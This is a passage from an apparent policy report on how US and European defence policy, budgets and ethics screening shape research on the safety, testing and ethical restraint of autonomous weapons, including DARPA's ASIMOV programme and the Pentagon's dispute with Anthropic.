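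Other requirements are easier to test. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or request the operator's input before continuing. It must work against an enemy who adapts, and resist tampering and hacking. The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain its technology, and trained operators must be able to switch its functions on and off.

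Most of DARPA's safety research could help a weapon meet one of these requirements. The monitors from Assured Autonomy could help keep it within limits, GARD's defences could help it withstand deception, and the work on explanation could help its operators. The requirement to stop or ask comes closest to conscience research, because the machine holds back. But a departure from the commander's intentions triggers it, whether or not that departure involves harm to anyone.

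The directive's definition of an unintended engagement reflects the same choice. It covers the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If an operator deliberately aimed at a clinic full of patients, the attack would be illegal but not unintended in this sense. The directive separately requires people who use these weapons to follow the law of war, but it doesn't require the machine to refuse an illegal order.

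Designers also cannot satisfy the directive with a weapon that rarely engages targets. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, and "never engaging targets" is explicitly ruled out as a solution. This is sensible for an army, but it requires researchers to measure restraint and effectiveness together.

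### Two reviews, and the weapons that avoid them

Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. In the first review, they check, among other things, that there are test plans and a preliminary legal review, and that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, "consistent with commander and operator intent". By the second review, the weapon's makers must have demonstrated what they planned. If they later substantially change the algorithms, the kinds of target or the places of use, they need new approvals.

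These reviews create demand for evidence, and a benchmark could supply some of it by counting how often a drone marks targets beside bystanders. But many weapons are exempt, including semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

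Software that isn't part of a weapon falls outside the directive. A program might draw up a list of strikes, and an officer might approve them all with little time to check any, without the program ever being reviewed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also calls for the definitions to be updated. A wider definition would affect research by requiring more programs to produce evidence about their behaviour.

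It is unclear how often the officials hold these reviews. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under formal assessment. If few weapons are reviewed, researchers can cite the rule in a proposal, but few weapon makers will urgently need their results.

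### Five principles and an order to make them testable

The defence secretary adopted the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Each suggests a different kind of research.

| Principle | What it asks for | Research it makes useful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible | Staff use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI | Displays and training that give people time to judge |
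| Equitable | The Pentagon takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias | Ways to find bias in data and results |
| Traceable | Staff understand the technology, and can audit its methods and data | Explanation and record-keeping |
| Reliable | The AI has defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness throughout its life | Testing, proof and resistance to attack |
| Governable | The AI does its job, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and has an off switch | Monitors, control and safe shutdown |

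None of the five principles mentions civilians, although the law of war protects them separately. "Governable" comes closest to a rule against harm, but it covers only unintended consequences. This partly explains why ASIMOV, which started from these principles, does not clearly provide for a machine that refuses an order.

In 2022 the Pentagon published its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which turned the principles into tasks for its offices under six headings, including troops' trust in their equipment and checking requirements. The 2023 directive applied both the principles and the pathway to AI in weapons. It also required the under secretary for research and the chief digital and AI officer to write "concrete, testable requirements" for putting them into practice.

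This order posed a research problem, because nobody had an accepted way to test whether a drone was "governable". A year later, DARPA cited both the directive and the pathway in its ASIMOV solicitation. Of all the programmes, ASIMOV offers the best documentary evidence that ethics research follows policy.

The revision mattered more for researchers than for weapons, because the 2012 version could not have required tests of ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted eight years later. Its effect on weapons may have been small. According to Breaking Defense, the document grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained the ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Pentagon's own account, reported that the core remained unchanged, and Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change".

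### Fewer testers and a new command

The Pentagon's operational test office judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions before the military relies on them. Under Directive 3000.09, it sets standards for such tests on autonomous weapons, decides whether the weapons it oversees have met them and approves the test plans for the largest programmes. This makes it an obvious potential user of ASIMOV's benchmarks.

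In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the office to cut its staff roughly in half, to 46 people. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's next budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Congress had not agreed to the cut by mid-November 2026, and a temporary law was keeping Pentagon funding at the previous year's level until 11 December.

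A smaller office might want an automated benchmark more, since one of DARPA's goals for ASIMOV was a test that needs less data. But it would still take staff to learn the benchmark, check that its simulated scenes resemble the real world and tell a general when a drone fails the test. Staff also need independence to report that failure.

Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he set in motion on 30 September 2026, raises the question of whether weapons testing would be independent. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a new way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A task force for autonomous warfare handles operational tests as well as training and deployment. A Senate bill would authorise a similar command with its own authority over such tests. Testers inside the command would know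 the weapons well, but their superiors would want those weapons in service. The project was moving quickly when Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on its next steps in December.

In 2025 Hegseth also moved to close the offices that worked on reducing civilian casualties, although the law requires the Pentagon to keep one of them, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. These offices could have helped researchers as well as commanders. A team simulating a strike that goes wrong needs to know how strikes usually go wrong, and people who study civilian deaths are well placed to explain that.

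The Pentagon still writes about civilian harm. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a new version of the military's targeting doctrine that officials approved in April 2026. The doctrine contains new material on civilian harm and a chapter on future targeting, which describes systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. It acknowledges a need for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them, which creates demand for ethics work without a budget or an office to do it.

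### "Any lawful use" and machines that say no

On 9 January 2026, as part of his new AI strategy, Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Liang, the order implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. It led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

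Anthropic's case on weapons was largely about reliability. The company said Claude was not yet reliable enough to make life-and-death decisions, according to *Armed robots are on the horizon*, a Washington Post report reprinted in The Spokesman-Review. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also warned that swarms of drones could form an unbeatable army. These worries call for different responses, because better testing could show that a model had become reliable enough, but a drone army would be more dangerous if it worked perfectly.

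Trump administration officials labelled Anthropic a risk to national security. OpenAI and other companies kept working with the military. OpenAI said it had secured protections against the use of its system in autonomous weapons, and later published a principle against supporting systems that use force "without appropriate levels of human authorization". This wording resembles the Pentagon's own phrase, and "appropriate" is equally hard to define in both.

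Taken literally, "any lawful use" allows a model that refuses unlawful orders, because such a model would still perform every lawful task. But someone has to decide what is lawful. If the Pentagon's lawyers approve a strike and the model refuses because it wrongly classifies the strike as unlawful, the supplier has in effect blocked a lawful use. An official who expects such errors will want fewer refusals of every kind.

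The Friends Committee on National Legislation's *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026) cites reporting that the Pentagon wanted its own AI that would rarely refuse military orders. This evidence is second-hand, and the Quaker group campaigns against such weapons. The Pentagon could also have harmless reasons to want fewer refusals, since a model that won't discuss explosives is of little use to a bomb disposal team. Still, the department has just fought a supplier over limits on use, so it is unlikely to fund research on how a machine might set more of them.

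The dispute may also have shifted some demand for ethics research to the companies. A supplier that promises not to support certain weapons needs a way to tell what its customer is doing with the model, and will want evidence of what the model does under pressure. The Pentagon has less reason to pay for that evidence if it has already insisted on the right to use the model anyway.

### What the June 2026 memorandum wants from researchers

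President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It replaces a Biden administration memorandum and sets out four aims for AI in national security: adoption, adaptation of commercial models, assurance and accountability. Trump blamed earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" and told agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay.

The memorandum requires agencies to prioritise research on technologies that make AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Trump also asked for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress funds it, and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. These instructions create demand for safety research and fit AI Forge, whose agenda DARPA published the same month.

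Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system. Steerability means being able to shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. A model steered to protect civilians would be as steerable as one steered to ignore them. The memorandum does not mention the five ethical principles or use the phrase "human judgment", though it requires AI to comply with the law and government policy, which might still include both.

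Most of the protections it names are for Americans. It forbids using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and its instruction on research refers to "constitutional protections". It mentions civilians in war zones once, in the opening paragraph, where Trump says AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to them.

The memorandum also responds to the Anthropic dispute by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which troops depend. Agencies must end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the new policy, subject to limited waivers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the ban as applying to actions without prior approval. The government could therefore approve a model with built-in refusals, but a supplier could not add them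 on its own, so research on refusal now needs the government's consent.

### The directive that has not appeared

Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year after that. The Pentagon was working on the new version in July. It appears not to have been published by early December, so nobody outside the government can say whether it is finished or what it contains.

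The memorandum requires the new directive to ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and to be consistent with the four aims. This could mean anything from modest edits to the removal of the ethical principles. Human Rights Watch had reported that a January memo seemed to drop the requirement for human judgement, but the 2023 directive remains the latest public version and still contains both that requirement and the order for testable ethics.

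### The unfinished defence bill

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, that would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law. According to Liang, this version would keep the two reviews and require "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", while urging the Pentagon to "maximize" its use of the technology.

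Several of its provisions would give researchers more to do:

- Weapons would have to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. That is hard for a large neural network.
- The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Researchers could use these to check whether simulated tests predict trouble in the field, if they had access.
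- The systems themselves would have to operate in compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

Directive 3000.09 puts the duty to follow the law mainly on the people who use a weapon. A rule that the system itself must comply with the law could be read as requiring it to refuse an unlawful order, which would make refusal a legal requirement that still needs a technical solution. Pentagon lawyers would more likely interpret it as a rule about how people design and use the weapon, and the bill's demand for human control supports that reading.

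Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York wanted tighter limits, and the committee rejected the strictest of them. The committee's text would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out her proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. The less detailed House version would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, which leaves most of the choices to Hegseth.

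The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Democrats voted against it mainly because of the war in Iran, so the narrow margin is weak evidence of how much support AI rules have. The Senate version had already stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin debate failed. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported in mid-November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Huber (2026), in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*, described the talks as still under way on 28 November.

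No final bill is known to have passed by early December. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and it must start again under the Democrats, who won both chambers in November. Jack Reed, the senator in line to lead the committee, co-wrote the bill on which its AI provisions were largely based, so they could return even if this version fails.

### Precision, speed and commanders who answer for it

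The administration first argues that AI can make force more accurate, as an American official told a United Nations meeting in 2026. The official also said that human judgement in war is "often flawed, even when legally compliant". Arkin made much the same argument for his ethical governor. Supporting either claim requires comparing what machines and soldiers do in similar circumstances. The official, who was arguing against international standards, did not offer such a comparison.

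The second part of the case is speed. Trump says rivals are deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, and the targeting doctrine suggests that the pace of future war may require fully autonomous systems. This is a fair reason to develop such weapons, but it is also a reason to test them more before a war, because a person supervising a very fast weapon will have less chance to correct it.

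The administration also holds that responsibility stays with commanders. Horowitz, who served under President Biden, makes a similar point. He says the military would use advanced autonomous weapons only after commanders had decided to use force and obtained legal clearance. He told the Washington Post that the last point at which a person is responsible may move, but that under Pentagon policy "human responsibility never goes away".

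Horowitz is right that older weapons already put time and distance between a decision and its result. But holding a commander responsible afterwards protects civilians only if the commander could have known what the weapon would do. Benchmarks and testers are needed to produce that knowledge, so his argument supports funding them. The argument is weaker if the Pentagon cuts the office that would tell commanders what to expect.

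Critics doubt that the promised limits will restrain anyone. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's treatment of constitutional rights and civil liberties "lip service". Ryan Gariepy, a Canadian robotics engineer who opposes autonomous weapons, told the Washington Post that such systems "fail in unexpected ways". António Guterres, the UN secretary general, objects to machines taking human lives however well they work, so no research result would resolve his objection.

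The critics' most painful example is an American strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab in February 2026, which killed at least 168 people according to the Friends Committee on National Legislation. The group cites early reports that overreliance on AI may have been partly to blame. The official investigation was still under way in November, so it is too early to call the strike a failure of AI. If investigators find that software helped select the school, that finding will create more demand for research on recognising civilians than any of the documents have.

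### Whether the research has changed

The documents are much stronger evidence that policy has changed than that research has. No public record shows officials cancelling an ethics programme because of the strategy, the dispute with Anthropic or the memorandum. Even if DARPA dropped ASIMOV's second phase, the reason could have been technical. The temporary funding law also generally prevented programmes planned for fiscal 2027 from starting, so a lack of new ethics programmes in autumn 2026 would be weak evidence of what the Pentagon wants.

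Earlier projects also weaken the claim that research follows policy. Arkin got his Army grant in 2006, six years before the first version of Directive 3000.09, because he proposed the idea and someone at the Army Research Office liked it. URSA had its ethics panel before the Pentagon adopted its five principles. In both cases, a willing official with a modest budget was enough. Policy seems to matter more when researchers want the military to adopt a common test, as ASIMOV's researchers do, because some office has to require its use.

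In 2023 officials wanted testable versions of ethical principles, but in 2025 and 2026 they wanted interpretability, control, robustness and steerability, and AI Forge followed. Some of this is a change of vocabulary, since "reliable" and "governable" already covered much of the same work. The part of the older policy that invited researchers to measure ethics as such has lost support, though it was never very large. It matters whether the new Directive 3000.09, when it appears, keeps the paragraphs that order "concrete, testable requirements" for the five principles, because those paragraphs gave ASIMOV's benchmarks an official purpose.

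## How much is spent on ethics and safety compared with autonomy

DARPA requested $22 million in fiscal 2025 for ASIMOV, its programme for scoring the ethics of autonomous weapons. That was roughly half of 1% of the agency's budget of about $4.4 billion, but more than DARPA requested for a programme to make ordinary drones autonomous. Whether the military does too little therefore depends on what counts as ethics research and what it is compared with.

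### Where the figures are

The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists the total for every line in the Pentagon's research budget. A single line can cover many programmes, which the Pentagon describes in separate justification books. DARPA's book is the first of five defence-wide volumes, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025). Defense One's *The big AI research DARPA is funding this year* (2024), which covers DARPA's budget request, gives the $22 million figure for ASIMOV.

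The amount an agency requests can differ from the amount it receives. *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*, from the data company HigherGov, lists a fiscal 2026 request of $1,733.5 million for DARPA's largest advanced technology line. The Department of War shows $1,618.1 million for that line, including $90 million from a separate law. The difference of about $115 million is more than five times ASIMOV's request for 2025.

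Keller reports that CoVar, one of ASIMOV's seven contractors, received $8 million for the 24-month programme. If all seven contracts were that size, they would cost $28 million a year, not far from the $22 million request. But the other contracts may be larger or smaller, and CoVar's total may include money for a second phase that DARPA could decline to fund. The Air Force Research Laboratory awarded the contract on DARPA's behalf, so a search limited to DARPA's own awards might miss it.

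The Pentagon first gave autonomy its own budget category in its request for fiscal 2026. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* puts the total at $13.4 billion, including $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground systems. The aircraft counted under autonomy include drones flown remotely by pilots on the ground. The total covers the systems themselves as well as research, so it is a poor comparison for the budget of a research programme like ASIMOV.

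### What spoils a count

Between fiscal 2025 and 2026, DARPA replaced all 13 of its budget lines for basic, applied and advanced research with eight new ones. One of them, described in HigherGov's *Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics*, received about $1.6 billion in 2026. It covers AI and cybersecurity along with materials, electronics and quantum computing, although its name doesn't mention AI. Another new line merges several of DARPA's earlier basic research efforts, according to HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*. A programme can therefore seem to disappear from the budget when only the name of its line has changed.

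DARPA doesn't always explain its budget cuts. Inside Defense reported that in its 2025 budget book, the agency cut more than $900 million from its five-year plans for sensor technology, across three budget lines, without giving a reason. If DARPA cut an ethics programme the same way, outsiders would know that the money had gone but not whether the research had failed, finished or lost favour.

Safety work can also be part of programmes with another purpose. URSA, the urban drone programme, had an ethics panel, but its budget was for finding hostile people. Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, estimated in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024) that about 70% of the agency's programmes involve AI, machine learning or autonomy, and said this made its work "really difficult to sum up". The Department of Defense's slides on the 2025 science budget use a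 single category, "Trusted AI & Autonomy", which combines work that a critic would want to separate.

Classified programmes leave a larger gap in the public figures. Forecast International's *DARPA’s Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026) lists a new DARPA project that took over work from an older line on network-centric warfare. Its 2026 request is $974 million, about a fifth of DARPA's budget for the year. According to HigherGov, the project funds classified programmes that the public budget books don't detail. Across the Pentagon, classified programmes make up $37.2 billion of the $210.4 billion research budget for 2026.

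Hidden safety work makes the ethics and safety total too low, and secret programmes probably make the autonomy total too low, since DARPA has more reason to hide a weapon than an ethics study. These errors don't cancel out. A public count can show whether a share is nearer 1% or 10%, but it can't reliably distinguish 1% from 2%.

### A ratio from the 2010s

One simple way to work out a share is to compare the Navy's moral competence project, which studied how robots might reason about norms, with DARPA's AI spending. The Navy granted the project $7.5 million over five years, or $1.5 million a year. In September 2018 DARPA announced that it would invest up to $2 billion in new AI research over the next five years, or up to $400 million a year. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon's $2 billion gamble on artificial intelligence* (2018), the aim was to explore how machines could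 acquire "human-like communication and reasoning capabilities", which critics say DARPA prefers to fund.

Share = $1.5 million ÷ $400 million = 0.00375, or about 0.4%

This comparison is only an illustration. The Navy announced its grant in 2014, so the two periods barely overlap. The grant was also not part of DARPA's pledge. The $2 billion was a maximum, and if DARPA spent half of it, the share would double to 0.75%. Some of the pledged money may also have gone to safety research, such as GARD, the programme on deceptive inputs that DARPA started in 2019.

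The Navy grant's share is higher when compared with spending from closer to the same time. In a briefing, the Department of Defense (2015) put its planned spending on autonomy research in fiscal 2015 at $149 million. The Navy's $1.5 million a year was about 1% of that. Both calculations suggest that the grant was small compared with spending on making machines capable, but neither includes any other ethics or safety project.

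### Three ways to count

The table covers fiscal 2024 to 2027 and compares ASIMOV's funding with DARPA's budget, two budget lines for testing and two measures of spending on autonomy. Most of the figures come from the Department of War. The DARPA total for 2024 is less reliable because it comes from *DARPA*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. A dash marks a year that was not counted.

| Millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
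| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASIMOV (requested) | 5 | 22 | – | – |
| DARPA as a whole | 4,122 | 4,409 | 4,789 | 5,039 |
| Operational test office | – | 349 | 336 | 112 |
| Test and evaluation research | – | 305 | 1,674 | 3,834 |
| Autonomous systems, all services (requested) | – | – | 13,400 | – |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | – | – | 226 | 54,600 |

The narrowest count includes only machine ethics. The Navy's five-year grant should have ended by 2024, leaving ASIMOV and In the Moment, DARPA's programme for copying human judgement. The funding requested for ASIMOV equalled about 0.1% of DARPA's budget in 2024 and 0.5% in 2025. These figures are minimums because they exclude In the Moment, whose cost is unclear.

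ASIMOV looks much bigger when compared with individual programmes. In the same 2025 request, DARPA sought $13.8 million for REMA, which adds autonomy to commercial and military drones, and nearly $41 million for AIR, which among other things would let unpiloted aircraft fly missions "with minimal human oversight", as Defense One reports. ASIMOV's $22 million was about 40% of those two combined. It was ordinary in size by DARPA's standards, but there were very few programmes like it.

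A wider count would add research on explanation, robustness and assurance, but too few figures are public to calculate a total. If In the Moment and three newer assurance programmes (AIQ, SABER and CLARA) each cost as much per year as DARPA requested for ASIMOV in 2025, the five programmes, including ASIMOV, would cost $110 million, or 2.3% of DARPA's 2026 budget. If all five cost twice as much, the share would be 4.6%. AI Forge, DARPA's programme of university projects, would add only $15 million if it funded ten projects at the first cycle's maximum of $1.5 million each.

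This wider count also depends on which programmes are included. DARPA requested $9.5 million in 2025 for research on how well language models reason, and one aim was "transparent and logical communications between humans and AI models". Transparency would help an officer spot a bad recommendation, but better communication would also make the model a more capable assistant, so only part of the programme can reasonably be counted as safety research.

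The widest count adds testing, which would be far larger than everything else in it. The operational test office had $349 million in 2025, about 16 times ASIMOV's request, but it tests all kinds of weapons, many of which contain no AI. The budget line for test and evaluation research is also not specific to AI.

The Pentagon has asked to cut the operational test office by two-thirds in 2027, from $336 million to $112 million. Within that, money for live-fire testing would fall from $108 million to $11 million. The separate line for test and evaluation research would more than double, to $3.8 billion. Safety spending therefore appears to collapse if only the test office is counted, but to rise sixfold since 2025 if both lines are added together.

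The critic has the better case on independence. Better test ranges and instruments don't replace staff who can report that a weapon failed.

### What the autonomy surge does to the ratio

Funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would rise from $226 million in 2026 to $54.6 billion under the 2027 request, nearly 11 times the request for the whole of DARPA. ASIMOV's 2025 request equals about 0.04% of that $54.6 billion.

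But $53.6 billion of the group's money falls under what the Pentagon calls its mandatory request, which is separate from the discretionary budget that Congress approves each year. The Department of War (2026) asked for $350 billion in mandatory money and $1.1 trillion in discretionary money across all its work. If Congress approves only the discretionary share, the group will get $1 billion.

Even then, testing would get far less money than autonomy. In 2026 the test office had about $1.49 for every dollar that went to the group. Under the 2027 request it would have about 0.2 cents, or 11 cents if the group gets only its $1 billion, a drop of more than 90% either way. These ratios exaggerate the change, because the group's line was small in 2026 and the Pentagon was already spending on autonomy elsewhere. The group may also pay for its own tests. Still, the request would expand autonomy while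 cutting the budget of the office that tests it, which is better evidence of "too little" spending than ASIMOV's small share of DARPA's budget.

DARPA's plans add to the need for testing. Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket* (2026) describes two requests to industry that could help a few operators direct many robots. A person supervising 50 drones instead of one is less likely to notice that a particular drone has picked the wrong target, so it matters more that testers find such errors beforehand.

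### Civilian and philanthropic money

Civilian funding for AI safety was also small when the Navy made its grant, so the Pentagon was not unusual in spending little on it. In August 2015, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, two early centres for research on AI risk, at about $1 million each. The Navy project's $1.5 million a year was more than either. Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for grants on AI risk, a third more than the Navy's total.

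As of 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI), which tests commercial AI models for the government, has a budget of $10 million a year, less than half what DARPA requested for ASIMOV alone in 2025. But a full civilian total would also include philanthropic grants, National Science Foundation research and the safety teams of AI companies. The companies' spending is probably the largest part and the hardest to measure, since their safety work overlaps with making products that customers will buy. It is unclear whether the Pentagon now devotes a larger share of its AI money to safety than civilians do.

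### Cheap research and neglected research

Defenders of the Pentagon can object that the share of spending is the wrong measure, because ethics research is cheap. Arkin's ethical governor cost the Army only $300,000, whereas a drone programme has to buy aircraft, hire test ranges and repair crashed aircraft. If machine ethics research needs $20 million a year and gets it, a share of 0.5% is not a problem.

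Ethics research needs little money in its early stages. A logician working on the doctrine of double effect needs a salary and a computer, and ten times the money wouldn't produce ten times the theorems. But low costs explain less of the spending gap as the work approaches a real weapon. Arkin tested his governor only in simulation, and ASIMOV's *REBAR* experiment used a simulated drone. Testing restraint on a real vehicle, with real sensors and people playing civilians, would cost about as much as any other field test. Ethics research has rarely reached that stage, which is partly why it has stayed cheap.

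Better signs of neglect would be good proposals that reviewers wanted to fund but couldn't, successful projects with no money for the next step, and working results that no one adopted. The record on these is mixed. The military is not known to have used either Brown University's model of human norms or Arkin's governor. In the Moment did better, since Kitware reports a second phase, on cybersecurity, and DARPA published a related call for small businesses. GARD did better still, because DARPA passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office.

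These cases suggest that the military adopts research that protects its systems more readily than research that restrains them. There are too few cases to prove this, and many of DARPA's other results also go unused. A fair test would be to check whether restraint projects lose funding more often than other projects of similar cost and maturity. If they did even after meeting their technical goals, that would be much stronger evidence of neglect than a share of 0.5%.

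## Defence funding of AI ethics outside the United States

DARPA's managers or the Pentagon's politics would be the obvious explanation if only the American military were slow to fund and adopt research that restrains its machines. If other defence funders are slow too, the cause is more likely to be what armed forces generally want from machines.

The European Union makes ethics a condition of funding, the Netherlands funds research on it, and Britain reviews AI projects against a set of principles. Australia funded research whose best-known product is a method for reviewing projects.

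### The weapon that Europe will not pay for

The European Commission, the EU's executive, runs the European Defence Fund, which gives grants to companies and laboratories that develop military technology together across borders. The fund's budget for 2021 to 2027 is €7.3 billion, according to the Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025). The Commission chose 57 projects worth €1 billion from the 2025 round, according to its *EDF 2025 Call Results*. The fund exists mainly to make Europe's defence industry more competitive, so it is closer to industrial policy than DARPA is.

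The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which established the European Defence Fund, bars the fund from paying to develop lethal autonomous weapons that strike humans "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over which targets they select and attack. The fund can still pay for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

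All 27 EU governments voted for the law. In *The European Defence Fund*, Anna Turek (2024) calls it the first binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. Turek is a lawyer at the European Parliament but wrote in a personal capacity for Article 36, a group that works to reduce harm from weapons. The exclusion covers only the EU's budget, so France or Germany could still develop the same weapon with its own money.

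The Commission's first draft mentioned lethal autonomous weapons only in the preamble. The Parliament then proposed to exclude those that lacked meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets. In the final text, lawmakers narrowed the exclusion to strikes against humans and to weapons without "the possibility for" such control.

Those extra words might allow the fund to pay for a drone that can attack after losing its radio link. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control. The makers of such a drone could argue that it is eligible because a person can control it until the jamming starts. A stricter official could reply that control has to be possible during the attack itself, and the wording partly supports this reading,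 since it refers to control "when carrying out strikes".

It is also unclear what counts as a strike against humans. In a critical survey of the autonomous weapons industry published in *AI*, Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026) describe an American sea mine from 1979 that launched a torpedo automatically when its sensors confirmed a target such as a submarine. The mine is designed to detect a machine, but submarines have crews, and the law's definitions do not settle whether sinking one would be a strike against humans. They define "control" only as decisive influence over a company.

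Anna Turek recommended inviting the fund's officials to international talks to explain how they apply the test, which suggests that outsiders did not know.

### Screening that starts with the applicant

Projects that the exclusion doesn't cover still go through an ethics procedure. Applicants first assess their own projects. With help from outside experts, Commission officials use those assessments to look for serious ethical issues, then assess the most troubling proposals more fully. They can write conditions into the funding agreement, and they must reject proposals they consider ethically unacceptable.

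Some of the questions are good. Applicants must state which functions of a weapon will be automated or autonomous, and whether the AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. If the AI advises people, applicants must explain how those people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of the decision. The guidelines also call for systems that people can explain and trace. A company could answer most of this by carefully describing its design, without doing any new research.

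By July 2024, 142 proposals had gone through ethics screening and six of them (about 4%) had gone on to a full assessment, according to the European Commission. Officials screen a proposal only if it is in line for funding or on the reserve list, and only if the applicant or an official has flagged an ethical issue. The fund had awarded 162 projects by then, so if the counts cover the same rounds, at least 20 funded projects had no ethics screening beyond the initial check.

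This seems inconsistent with what the Commission said about its 2024 round. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Record-breaking industrial interest under the 2024 round of the European Defence Fund* reproduces a statement in which the Commission promised an ethics screening of "all projects". Officials may have counted the first look as screening, or they may have changed the procedure.

Six full assessments is a low number for a fund that develops weapons, but the reason is unclear. Companies may have avoided projects that they expected officials to reject, in which case the rule was working. Officials may also have accepted weak answers. The Commission's table doesn't show how many projects were rejected or whether any applicant changed a design, information that would help to distinguish these explanations.

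In May 2024 the European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT) asked for all documents on the ethical and legal review of 101 funded projects. It published the correspondence as *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund*. According to Brunet (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, a report for a peace research centre in Barcelona, the Commission treated the request as one for four general documents. One was already public, and the Commission refused to release the other three. Its secretariat released them in August after ENAAT appealed.

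Brunet says the three documents amount to lists of treaties and references and do not meet the minimum requirements for a proper ethical assessment. He also calls the applicants' self-assessments a box-ticking exercise. He wants Europe to disarm, so he is unlikely to judge the process generously, and his report does not show that officials approved a project they should have rejected. But the law requires the Commission to make its ethics procedures "as transparent as possible", and a refusal that its own secretariat overturned within weeks falls short of that.

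In November 2023 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission makes sure the fund's outside experts have no conflicts of interest. Agence Europe's *European Defence Fund, European Ombudsman enquires about management of experts* notes that the Commission does not have to publish the experts' names, contrary to its usual practice. These experts judge technical merit and help with the ethics screening, according to European Business Review.

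The most important limit is that ethics is not among the six criteria judges use to score proposals, which include innovation, competitiveness and cooperation across borders. Suppose two groups propose similar drones, both pass the ethics screening, and one group spends an extra €2 million on teaching its drone to recognise surrender. That work improves the group's score only if the judges see it as innovation, and the extra cost counts against it. None of the fund's 17 research categories, which include air combat, cyber defence and sensors, is devoted to ethics.

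The weapons exclusion will end with the current fund unless lawmakers repeat it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on establishing the European Competitiveness Fund* (2025) would repeal the present law and fold defence research into a larger fund. EU governments agreed their negotiating position in June 2026. They say it would bring the new fund's defence rules into line with the existing ones, according to the Brussels Times' *EU advances plan to consolidate funding tools, pushing clean tech, defence* (2026), but this general claim does not guarantee that the exclusion will survive.

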